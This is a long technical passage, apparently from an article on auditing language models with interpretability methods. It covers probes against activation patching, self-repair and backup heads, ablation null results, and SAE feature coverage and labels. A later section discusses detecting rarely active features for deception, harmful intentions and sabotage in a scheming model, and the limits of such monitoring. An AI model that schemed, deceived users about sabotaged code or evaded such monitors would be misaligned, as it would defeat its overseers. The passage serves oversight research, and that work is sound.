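Random subsets can represent a layer well even if the behaviour depends on a small circuit, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. Only an intervention, such as activation patching, shows whether the output depends on that information.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what probes can read from a vision transformer's tokens with what affects its answer. The model treats pieces of an image as tokens, and they trained it to count black shapes and report the count through an extra token called CLS. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the tokens for the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count from the same tokens much less accurately, yet patching one of them could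 change the answer from one to two.

The CLS token contained a readable count by the middle layers, but patching the token worked only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the model may still be adding information to CLS in the middle layers, which would weaken the effect of a patch there.

A component can affect a network's output even if its value alone doesn't help predict that output. Suppose two neurons are each +1 or −1 at random, and the output depends only on whether they agree. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the output, but flipping either one changes it.

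Language models show the same gap between the information that can be read from them and the information they use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in *Decodability is Not Causality*, and found that the SAE features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relationships were often readable in Qwen3 14B but had little influence on its word predictions, while two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures. Readability is therefore sometimes a good guide to what a model uses, but the auditor has to check whether the model uses the information found.

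Information can also remain readable after attempts to remove it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed up to 100 dimensions associated with the language of a text, and newly trained probes still identified the language with at least 99.7% accuracy.

Causal tests on a model's last layer gave very different results. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that setting a few "outlier" dimensions with extreme activity to zero greatly reduced accuracy for most models, whereas zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. Keeping only that many random dimensions left accuracy below 0.1%.

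If deleting random components does little harm, that doesn't show that a behaviour is spread across many components, because the deletions may have missed a small circuit. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling a random 15% of neurons barely affected performance, while disabling selected groups containing less than 2% of neurons could damage it substantially. Backup components could also hide the effect of random deletions by compensating for the deleted components.

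### A toy network with both properties

A small artificial example shows how a fact can be readable almost everywhere and used almost nowhere. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and the fact b is +1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. The activities and the output are

neurons 1 to 5: h = b

neurons 6 to 1,000: h = b + 5e

output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅

Here e is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each neuron. It stands for all the unrelated things the neuron responds to. A positive output selects a plural verb and a negative one selects a singular verb.

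The last 995 neurons don't affect the output. Each one alone predicts b poorly, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. A probe that predicts b from the sign of the average of n of these neurons is right with probability Φ(√n/5), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Random neurons in the sample | Probe accuracy from bystanders alone | Chance of including at least one of the five |
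|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 23% |
| 100 | 98% | 41% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 67% |

An auditor with 100 random neurons can read b with about 98% accuracy, even in the 59% of samples where none of the neurons affects the output. The chance that a sample contains all five neurons of the circuit is about one in 110,000.

Setting the five to zero makes the output zero for every sentence, so it can no longer determine the verb. A probe on the 995 bystanders still recovers b almost perfectly. Ablating the bystanders instead of the five leaves the output unchanged.

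Now suppose the bystanders, neurons 6 to 1,000, contain only noise, so that h = 5e for each of them. The output and the five-neuron circuit are unchanged, but a probe on 100 random neurons can read b only if the sample includes at least one of the five. In the 59% of samples that include none of them, the probe does no better than guessing. A failed probe on a random subset therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks the information or that the model doesn't use it.

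## When altering one component shows nothing

A component can matter to a behaviour and still look irrelevant when an auditor alters it, usually because other parts of the model make up for its loss.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose GPT-2 small produces a behaviour whenever at least one of two particular attention heads is working, and not otherwise. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour. One-at-a-time ablation therefore has zero sensitivity to this mechanism, so its power is zero even if the auditor tests all 144 heads.

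Ablating heads in pairs would reveal the mechanism, but 144 heads form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs, and only one reveals it. The auditor would have to test 9,782 pairs for a 95% chance of including that one. The 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs.

Larger groups need fewer tests. A random group that holds a fraction q of the heads contains both relevant heads with a probability of about q². The exact figures for GPT-2 small are:

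| Heads ablated together | Chance that the group contains both | Random groups for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.9% | 338 |
| 30 | 4.2% | 70 |
| 72 | 25% | 11 |

However, removing a large group damages other functions too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a group of 184 of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large destroyed the model's ability to predict repeated text. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which means the model typically gave the right next token about 120 times less probability. Even ablating random groups as controls destroyed 20% to 24% of the ability. If a behaviour disappears after an auditor ablates half of the heads, the model may have stopped working in general.

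### Joint necessity and cancellation

When a behaviour needs two components jointly, single ablations find them, since removing either one stops the behaviour. The table compares four ways components A and B can combine. In a "broken" run, neither component carries its normal signal.

| How A and B combine | Remove A from a working run | Remove both | Restore A in a broken run |
|---|---|---|---|
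| Either is enough | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| The output needs both | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Each adds 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| A adds 1, B subtracts 1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the first three OR, AND and ADDER gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They show that removal finds every part of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and that restoration does the reverse. An auditor who can run both tests would therefore find the two interchangeable heads with 144 restorations. But restoration requires a matched prompt on which the behaviour fails, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour may not have.

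Chen and colleagues checked this on indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing one connection into an OR gate did very little. They had classified the connections by whether removal or restoration revealed them, so the small effect of removing one OR connection follows partly from the classification, and the result is weaker support than it seems.

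They also describe what happens if a search doesn't restore parts whose removal was harmless. The search discards whichever of two interchangeable parts it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. It therefore finds only the half of the mechanism that it tested second.

Cancellation causes the opposite problem to redundancy. In the last row of the table, each component has a visible effect alone, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. An auditor who tests only groups could miss them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in GPT-2 small. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but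 raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name.

### Early evidence of self-repair

When Wang and colleagues mapped that circuit in 2022, they ablated the heads that normally copy the name and found "backup" heads that copied it instead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behavior, which researchers call self-repair, in whole layers during factual recall. Ablating one attention layer made another increase its effect.

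Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, including a million tokens in Pythia-1B. They measured each head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They then compared this with how far the score dropped when they ablated the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

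Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Some of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of the repair to this, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Some also came from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds x and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head removes both contributions and the score falls by only 0.3x.

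### Removing the main heads first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn self-repair into a way of finding backups. They first ablate a known set of main components and then look for others whose importance has grown:

score = (effect of ablating the candidate after removing the main set) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

Each effect is the squared size of the change in the model's output, with more weight on changes that alter its predictions.

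They also prove that some backups can't be found without removing the main set. In a simplified version of their proof, the output is

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the main set is working and 0 if it isn't, and b is the backup's activity, normally 1. In the intact model, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is also zero. A component with no connection to the output would give identical results. After the main set is gone, the output equals b and the backup is decisive.

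The main test used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had documented three main name-copying heads and eight backups. The intact model had a margin of 2.57, meaning the right name was about 13 times as likely as the wrong one.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects on the margin | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
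| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

An auditor who added up the effects of removing each head alone would attribute 26% of the margin to these heads, but removing them together reduces the margin by 51%. Ablating the main heads one at a time also has little effect, averaging 0.1, even though their direct contributions add up to 2.52.

Gong and colleagues measure success by the probability that a backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best gradient method on the intact model. Scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 ablation passes over the prompts, far fewer than testing every pair would take. The top of the ranking is less reliable, since only four of the eight backups were in the top eight and about six were in the top twenty.

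The method requires the auditor to know at least part of the main set. When Gong and colleagues removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. Removing just one of the three main heads gave 0.94, but removing four irrelevant heads along with the main three lowered the score to 0.74. A random sample could therefore be a starting point if the auditor recognises the main head in it. Direct contributions would help with this, because they reveal heads that look minor under ablation.

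An auditor can also find these backups without ablating anything. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity correlates with that of the main heads scored 0.93. The proof rules out only tests that use each component's activity, gradient and ablation effect separately. But the attention test requires the auditor to know what a name-copying head looks like, which is much harder for an unfamiliar mechanism.

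Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. The scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 combinations of prompt template and main set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose always mattered more than random ones, but a gradient method on the intact model did about as well on average.

### Opposition that is already there

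Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is usually opposition that was already present. Later components constantly counteract a signal, and this opposition eases when the signal is removed.

They tested this by varying the signal gradually in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a "dose" λ, which is 1 at their normal value, 0 halfway to their value on the opposite statement and −1 at that opposite value. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

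contribution = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the component's response to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight.

For one Gemma neuron on true statements, *own* is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. Its contribution is therefore −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 with the signal neutralised and +0.40 with the signal reversed. An experimenter who compared only the intact and neutralised models would see the neuron offset 0.73 of the loss, although it follows the same rule at all three doses.

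Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth. The lines predicted contributions fairly well at doses left out of the fit (R² between 0.65 and 0.91), which is evidence against components switching on suddenly. However, curves predicted them better, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a straight line from other shapes.

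They repeated the experiment on indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also supports this, reporting that layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token, even without ablation.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts overlap more than their language suggests. A head with *own* = 0.1 and γ = −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is neutralised. It follows the straight-line law and is also a dormant backup. In Gong and colleagues' own data, the backups responded gradually. As the main heads were weakened in steps of 25%, the average size of the backups' output rose from 1.00 to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times normal.

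Their figures also suggest that both processes occur. When they removed the three main heads, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 (from 0.57 to 1.68), and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17 (from −0.77 to +0.39). About half of the compensation therefore came from heads whose net contribution had been against the right name.

The accounts conflict over one head, L10H6 (head 6 in layer 10). Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup whose direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in it, perhaps because they altered only two of the three main heads and measured total rather than direct effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the backups with and without the main heads, and no single description fits all of the heads they tested. L10H6's effect grew by 0.10 after they removed the main heads.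 L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), as a counterweight would. L10H2, already slightly helpful, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and three others barely changed.

Ablating a component that opposes the behaviour makes the behaviour stronger, so an auditor can find it by counting increases as well as decreases. Ablating a dormant backup does not change the behaviour in either direction. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the alignment between two components' weights predicts the strength of their coupling, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. An auditor could use this alignment to shortlist components that may compensate for a known one before running any ablations.

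### How the replacement changes the result

Ahmad and colleagues show that the usual replacements for a component's activity (zero, an average or its activity on an unrelated input) amount to different doses:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's values on the two matched prompts, and Δ is its value on the opposite prompt minus its value on the current one. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Replacing it with 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, twice as far as a full reversal. An auditor who thinks they have deleted the signal has in fact inverted it.

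Replacing a component's activity with its average isn't always neutral either. For the two main heads that Ahmad and colleagues altered in GPT-2 small, this replacement gave a typical dose near zero, but the dose fell outside −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

The choice of what replaces a component's activity also affects how well single ablation finds backups. In Gong and colleagues' tests, single ablation scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with activity from other inputs and 0.75 with averages. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a helpful head could even raise the score of the right token, because of the rescaling after the head.

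The direction of patching matters at least as much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched L9H9, one of the main name-copying heads, in both directions. Restoring it in a disturbed run raised the margin by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Disturbing it in a working run lowered the margin by only 0.29, the twelfth largest. Restoration also ranked four backup heads between 4th and 12th, while disturbance ranked them between 15th and 128th. But restoration alone would have missed most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because these work only in combination with others.

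Whether a head looks relevant can depend on which prompt supplies the replacement. L5H5 ranked second of the 144 heads by disturbance when the replacement came from a prompt with three different names, but it wasn't in the top 26 when the replacement came from a prompt with the two names swapped. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the replacement carries much of the information the auditor was trying to remove.

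### What a null result supports

If ablating a component has no effect, the auditor can conclude that the behaviour didn't need that component on those prompts, with that replacement and with the rest of the model intact. If ablating each of 300 randomly drawn components has no effect, the rule of three limits the prevalence of individually necessary components to about 1%, but it doesn't limit the prevalence of components that take part in the behaviour.

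Altering one component is still useful. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones often remain visible when repair is incomplete. But they warn that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts. In GPT-2 small, repair can greatly shrink the effect of altering even the main heads.

Some null results come from a measure that is too coarse. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models answering questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any single head did not. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%. But single ablations shifted the margin between answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so an auditor who recorded margins would have seen an effect.

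A follow-up test on a group of components can also be inconclusive. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a chest X-ray model with heads that seemed to respond to annotations on the images. Zeroing the most suspicious head changed 5% of predictions, and zeroing three such heads changed 10%. Neither ablation affected annotated images more than normal ones. The paper concludes that the annotation signal is spread over more heads, but the result is just as consistent with the signal being too weak to matter. A group ablation that affected annotated images more than normal ones would be evidence of redundancy.

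A null result is stronger when several kinds of intervention agree. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that removing heads, scrambling attention or ablating MLPs had no effect on a model of gene activity. It covers 13 ablation conditions, including whole layers and random controls, and argues that no subset of heads is likely to hold a concentrated signal. That is reasonable for the groups tested, but 13 conditions can't rule out that some small set of interchangeable heads among the model's 324 holds the signal.

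*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard for calling components unimportant. The output must stay the same whichever subset of them is removed, even if some are removed only partly. Two interchangeable heads would each pass if ablated alone, but they couldn't both count as unimportant, because removing them together changes the output. There are too many subsets to check, so the method tests random ones and also uses gradients to search for the most damaging combinations.

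## Whether the list of components is complete and the labels are right

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it was drawn from. Even a perfect test can't reveal a component missing from that list, and some kinds of component are much harder to list completely than others.

### Complete lists and learned lists

A model's design fixes its heads and neurons, so an auditor can list all of them, but one unit may serve several functions. Anthropic researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They also compared a random set of SAE features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. An auditor could therefore inspect every neuron and still not recognise most of what these features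 describe.

SAE features are easier to read, but the list of features an SAE learns can have large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Anthropic researchers found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features. The model must represent the other boroughs somehow, but an auditor who sampled from this list could not draw a feature for them.

### A test with known features

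Nobody knows the full list of true features in a real language model, so we can't directly measure what share of them an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activity pattern by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE on these patterns, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

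To check whether an SAE had recovered a true feature, they looked for the SAE feature with the most similar direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A similarity above 0.8 is a reasonable standard for recovery.

When all the true features were equally common, one type of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. The patterns therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but three of the four training methods didn't find them.

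In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one pattern in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The reconstructions from all four types still explained about 71% of the variance in the activity.

The range of frequencies helps explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. If the recovered features are the most common ones, 9% of the features account for about 59% of all activations, and 43% account for about 99%, so an SAE gains very little in reconstruction by learning the rest.

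The artificial features were independent, whereas real ones probably occur in related groups, so these percentages aren't estimates of a real SAE's coverage. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four types on a benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true features and the others did much worse. But TopK had no such advantage when they tested it on a real language model. The experiment is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show a list is complete, but weaker evidence about how much any particular list omits.

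### Different seeds, different lists

Researchers can test a real SAE indirectly by training it again. If training finds the model's true features, a second run with different random starting values should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They did this twice, once using the directions that determine when each feature activates (the encoder) and once using the directions each feature adds to the reconstruction (the decoder). They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

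Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting the feature's activity. If every unmatched feature were real, the two Pythia runs together would have found 1.58 times as many features as either alone, and each list would contain at most 63% of the true features.

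Larger dictionaries tend to agree less from one run to the next. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of features had a match in a second run for SAEs with 512 features, 87% for those with 4,096 and 55% for those with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also allowed twice as many features to be active at once. An auditor who chooses a larger dictionary to improve coverage may therefore get a list of features that depends more on the starting values.

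Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more reassuring interpretation. They trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. When they compared decoder directions alone, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, partly because the matching rule was looser.

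The unstable features affected the model less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. To allow for this difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable ones still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

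Unstable features also came from similar regions of the activity space in every run. Two SAEs can divide the same region into different features without either missing the region. If this explains most of the disagreement, coverage is better than the overlap between lists suggests. But the prevalence of relevant features could still differ between runs, because each run divides the region differently.

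Agreement between runs can't reveal a feature that every run misses. In the artificial experiment, the SAEs consistently favoured common features, so every run could miss the same rare ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also measured importance on ordinary text, where a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would have little effect.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the list of features has stopped changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched it under a strict rule. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the lists converge as data increases, but the proof assumes that a single best list exists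 and that training finds it. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable the features are across seeds alongside reconstruction, so that auditors would at least know how arbitrary the list they sample from is.

### What reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction always differs somewhat from the activity it describes. An auditor can add this difference to the frame as one extra component, so that the frame accounts for all the activity. But the extra component has no label and may contain many mechanisms.

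*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the activity that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activity and a part that it can't. The unpredictable part affects the model's performance in proportion to its size. It is also harder for another SAE to learn than the predictable part, which suggests that it contains a smaller proportion of ordinary features that a larger SAE would find. If so, training ever larger SAEs may not be enough to complete the list of components.

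### How coverage limits power

Let c be the coverage of the frame, meaning here the probability that it contains the components relevant to the audit. If they are in the frame, the earlier formula gives the chance of finding at least one. If they aren't, the chance is zero. With prevalence p among the listed components, sensitivity s and a sample of n,

power = c × (1 − (1 − ps)^n)

The bracketed term can't exceed 1, so power can't exceed c. The table assumes perfect sensitivity and a prevalence of 1% whenever the relevant features are listed. It uses the borough and synthetic figures as example values of c.

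| Listed features read | Power at c = 100% | Power at c = 60% | Power at c = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 38% | 5.7% |
| 299 | 95% | 57% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 60% | 9.0% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 9.0% |

At 9% coverage, reading the whole list instead of 299 features raises the chance of detection by less than half a percentage point. The auditor would do better to spend the remaining effort improving the list.

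The list is more likely to cover a behaviour that has several relevant features, if including any one of them is enough. If each of ten features independently has a 9% chance of being listed, there is a 61% chance that at least one is. However, features for the same rare behaviour will probably be missing together, because they are all active on the same rare inputs.

Coverage also limits how much an auditor can learn from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a deception mechanism, reads every listed feature with perfect sensitivity, and finds nothing. The probability of such a mechanism falls to 29% at 60% coverage, but only to 48% at 9% coverage.

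### Features that almost never activate

Coverage is probably worst for the features that matter most to a safety audit. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* discusses three candidate safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Roger Grosse wrote them for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They were not an official plan, and Grosse acknowledged that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage by the model.

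One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability. Developers would identify "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them during use. If these features activated more than a handful of times, the developers would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features, which by definition almost never activate in normal use. An SAE generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data, and automated labelling also needs examples of the feature being active.

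Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in that text, and one appearance is unlikely to be enough for the SAE to learn it. If the SAE did learn it, a routine filter might still remove it from the list of components to be sampled. When Korznikov and colleagues tested labels, they excluded as "dead" any feature active on fewer than one token in a million.

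Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways to activate these features on purpose:

- Train the SAE on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope that its features carry over.
- Record the model's activity while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write.
- Instruct the model to behave badly. This can't be enough by itself, because a safe model should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when told to.
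- Alter the model's internal activity to induce bad behaviour.

All four depend on the same features being active when the model misbehaves by itself. A feature that is active while the model reads about a harmful plan might represent the topic rather than the intention. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this transfer is likely, but would find it difficult to become highly confident in it. Testing it would require realistic examples of misaligned models. Researchers can make some of these by training on poisoned data, but a realistic schemer is much harder to produce, and waiting to catch a real one is dangerous.

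He was more hopeful about features that are worrying only in certain contexts. For example, a model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman. A deception feature learned from that role might also be active when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe, but researchers would have to check this.

### What a good label has to beat

A feature in the sample is useful only if the auditor recognises what it does, usually from a label written by a language model. The standard way to check a label is to give it to a second language model and ask it to predict which passages activate the feature. A high score alone is weak evidence, since labels for features from networks with random parameters often score about as well.

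Korznikov and colleagues made a different comparison. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at or near random values:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions used for reconstruction stayed at their random starting values.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when features activate stayed random.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

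On the label check, where guessing would score 0.5, 200 randomly chosen features from a fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88. The table shows how the same type of SAE did on three other measures. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept. The editing score measures how well changes to the features alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

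| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but that conclusion relies on choosing the best baseline for each of three measures. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three.

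The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction that reaches 0.6 can have learned a great deal. The results still show that high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

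### Labels for clinical-trial features

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) provides a clearer comparison for labels. The main task was to predict from a clinical trial's written plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. Shen described the activity of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three ways: with 65,536 SAE features, with 65,536 random directions, and with the layer's 4,096 original dimensions. Shen calls the original dimensions neurons, but they are dimensions of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons described earlier.

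For each description, a simple probe selected the components most useful for the prediction. A language model named each component after seeing six passages that strongly activated it and six that didn't. A second model then received only the name and had to sort ten active passages from ten inactive ones. The passing score allows at most three mistakes in 20.

The standard test used the passages that activated the component most strongly. A harder test also included passages that activated it weakly. Shen repeated both tests on a second task, predicting how many people would enrol in a trial.

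| Task and test | SAE features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, standard | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Completion, harder | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Enrolment, standard | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Enrolment, harder | 16% | 7% | 7% |

Guessing would pass only about 0.1% of the time, so luck in sorting the passages doesn't explain the 20% pass rate for random directions. A trained model's activity is organised by meaning, and even a random direction will sometimes be most active on passages that have something in common. The random directions were also nearly as good as the SAE features at predicting completion (62.9% accuracy compared with 64.8%).

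A baseline of random directions removes the part of the success rate that an arbitrary direction would also achieve. On the standard completion test, the SAE's advantage is 26 percentage points, not 46. To turn this into a share of features, suppose that some SAE features are meaningful and always pass, while the rest pass as often as random directions do. Then

meaningful share = (observed rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate)

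which gives (0.46 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 33%. If meaningful features sometimes fail, the share is higher. The same calculation for the harder test gives 22%. The 95% of components with usable labels in *ICA Lens* would likewise be easier to interpret next to a figure for random directions on the same test.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Random directions in a trained model show how much of a label's success comes from the way the model organises its activity, while an SAE trained on a random network shows how much comes from patterns in the text and the labelling method. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a random GPT-2 could still earn high label scores, but few of them reappeared across seeds. Checking stability across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that is not visible in the label scores.

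Shen's results favour SAE features over the alternatives, particularly on the completion task. But the 46% covers only features selected with a probe for their usefulness, so it isn't an estimate for the whole SAE. In a much broader set of 11,082 features, only 1,772 names (16%) passed a similar test with twelve passages. Even that set excludes most of the SAE's 65,536 features, since a feature had to be active on at least 30 of the passages to receive a name. The figure for features drawn at random from the full list could be quite different.

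The gap between the two tests matters to an auditor as well. Many labels describe a feature's strongest activations but not its weaker ones. If a feature influences a behaviour through weak activations, an auditor who reads its label may dismiss the feature.

### Why most flagged components can be irrelevant

When relevant components are rare, even an accurate way of reading labels produces mostly false alarms. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the auditor flags an irrelevant component. The share of flagged components that are relevant is

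ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one component in 10,000 is relevant, sensitivity is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The share is then

0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) = 0.9%

About 43 of the 425,984 Gemma features in the list would be relevant. The auditor would flag 38 of those and about 4,260 irrelevant ones. For half of the flagged features to be relevant, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

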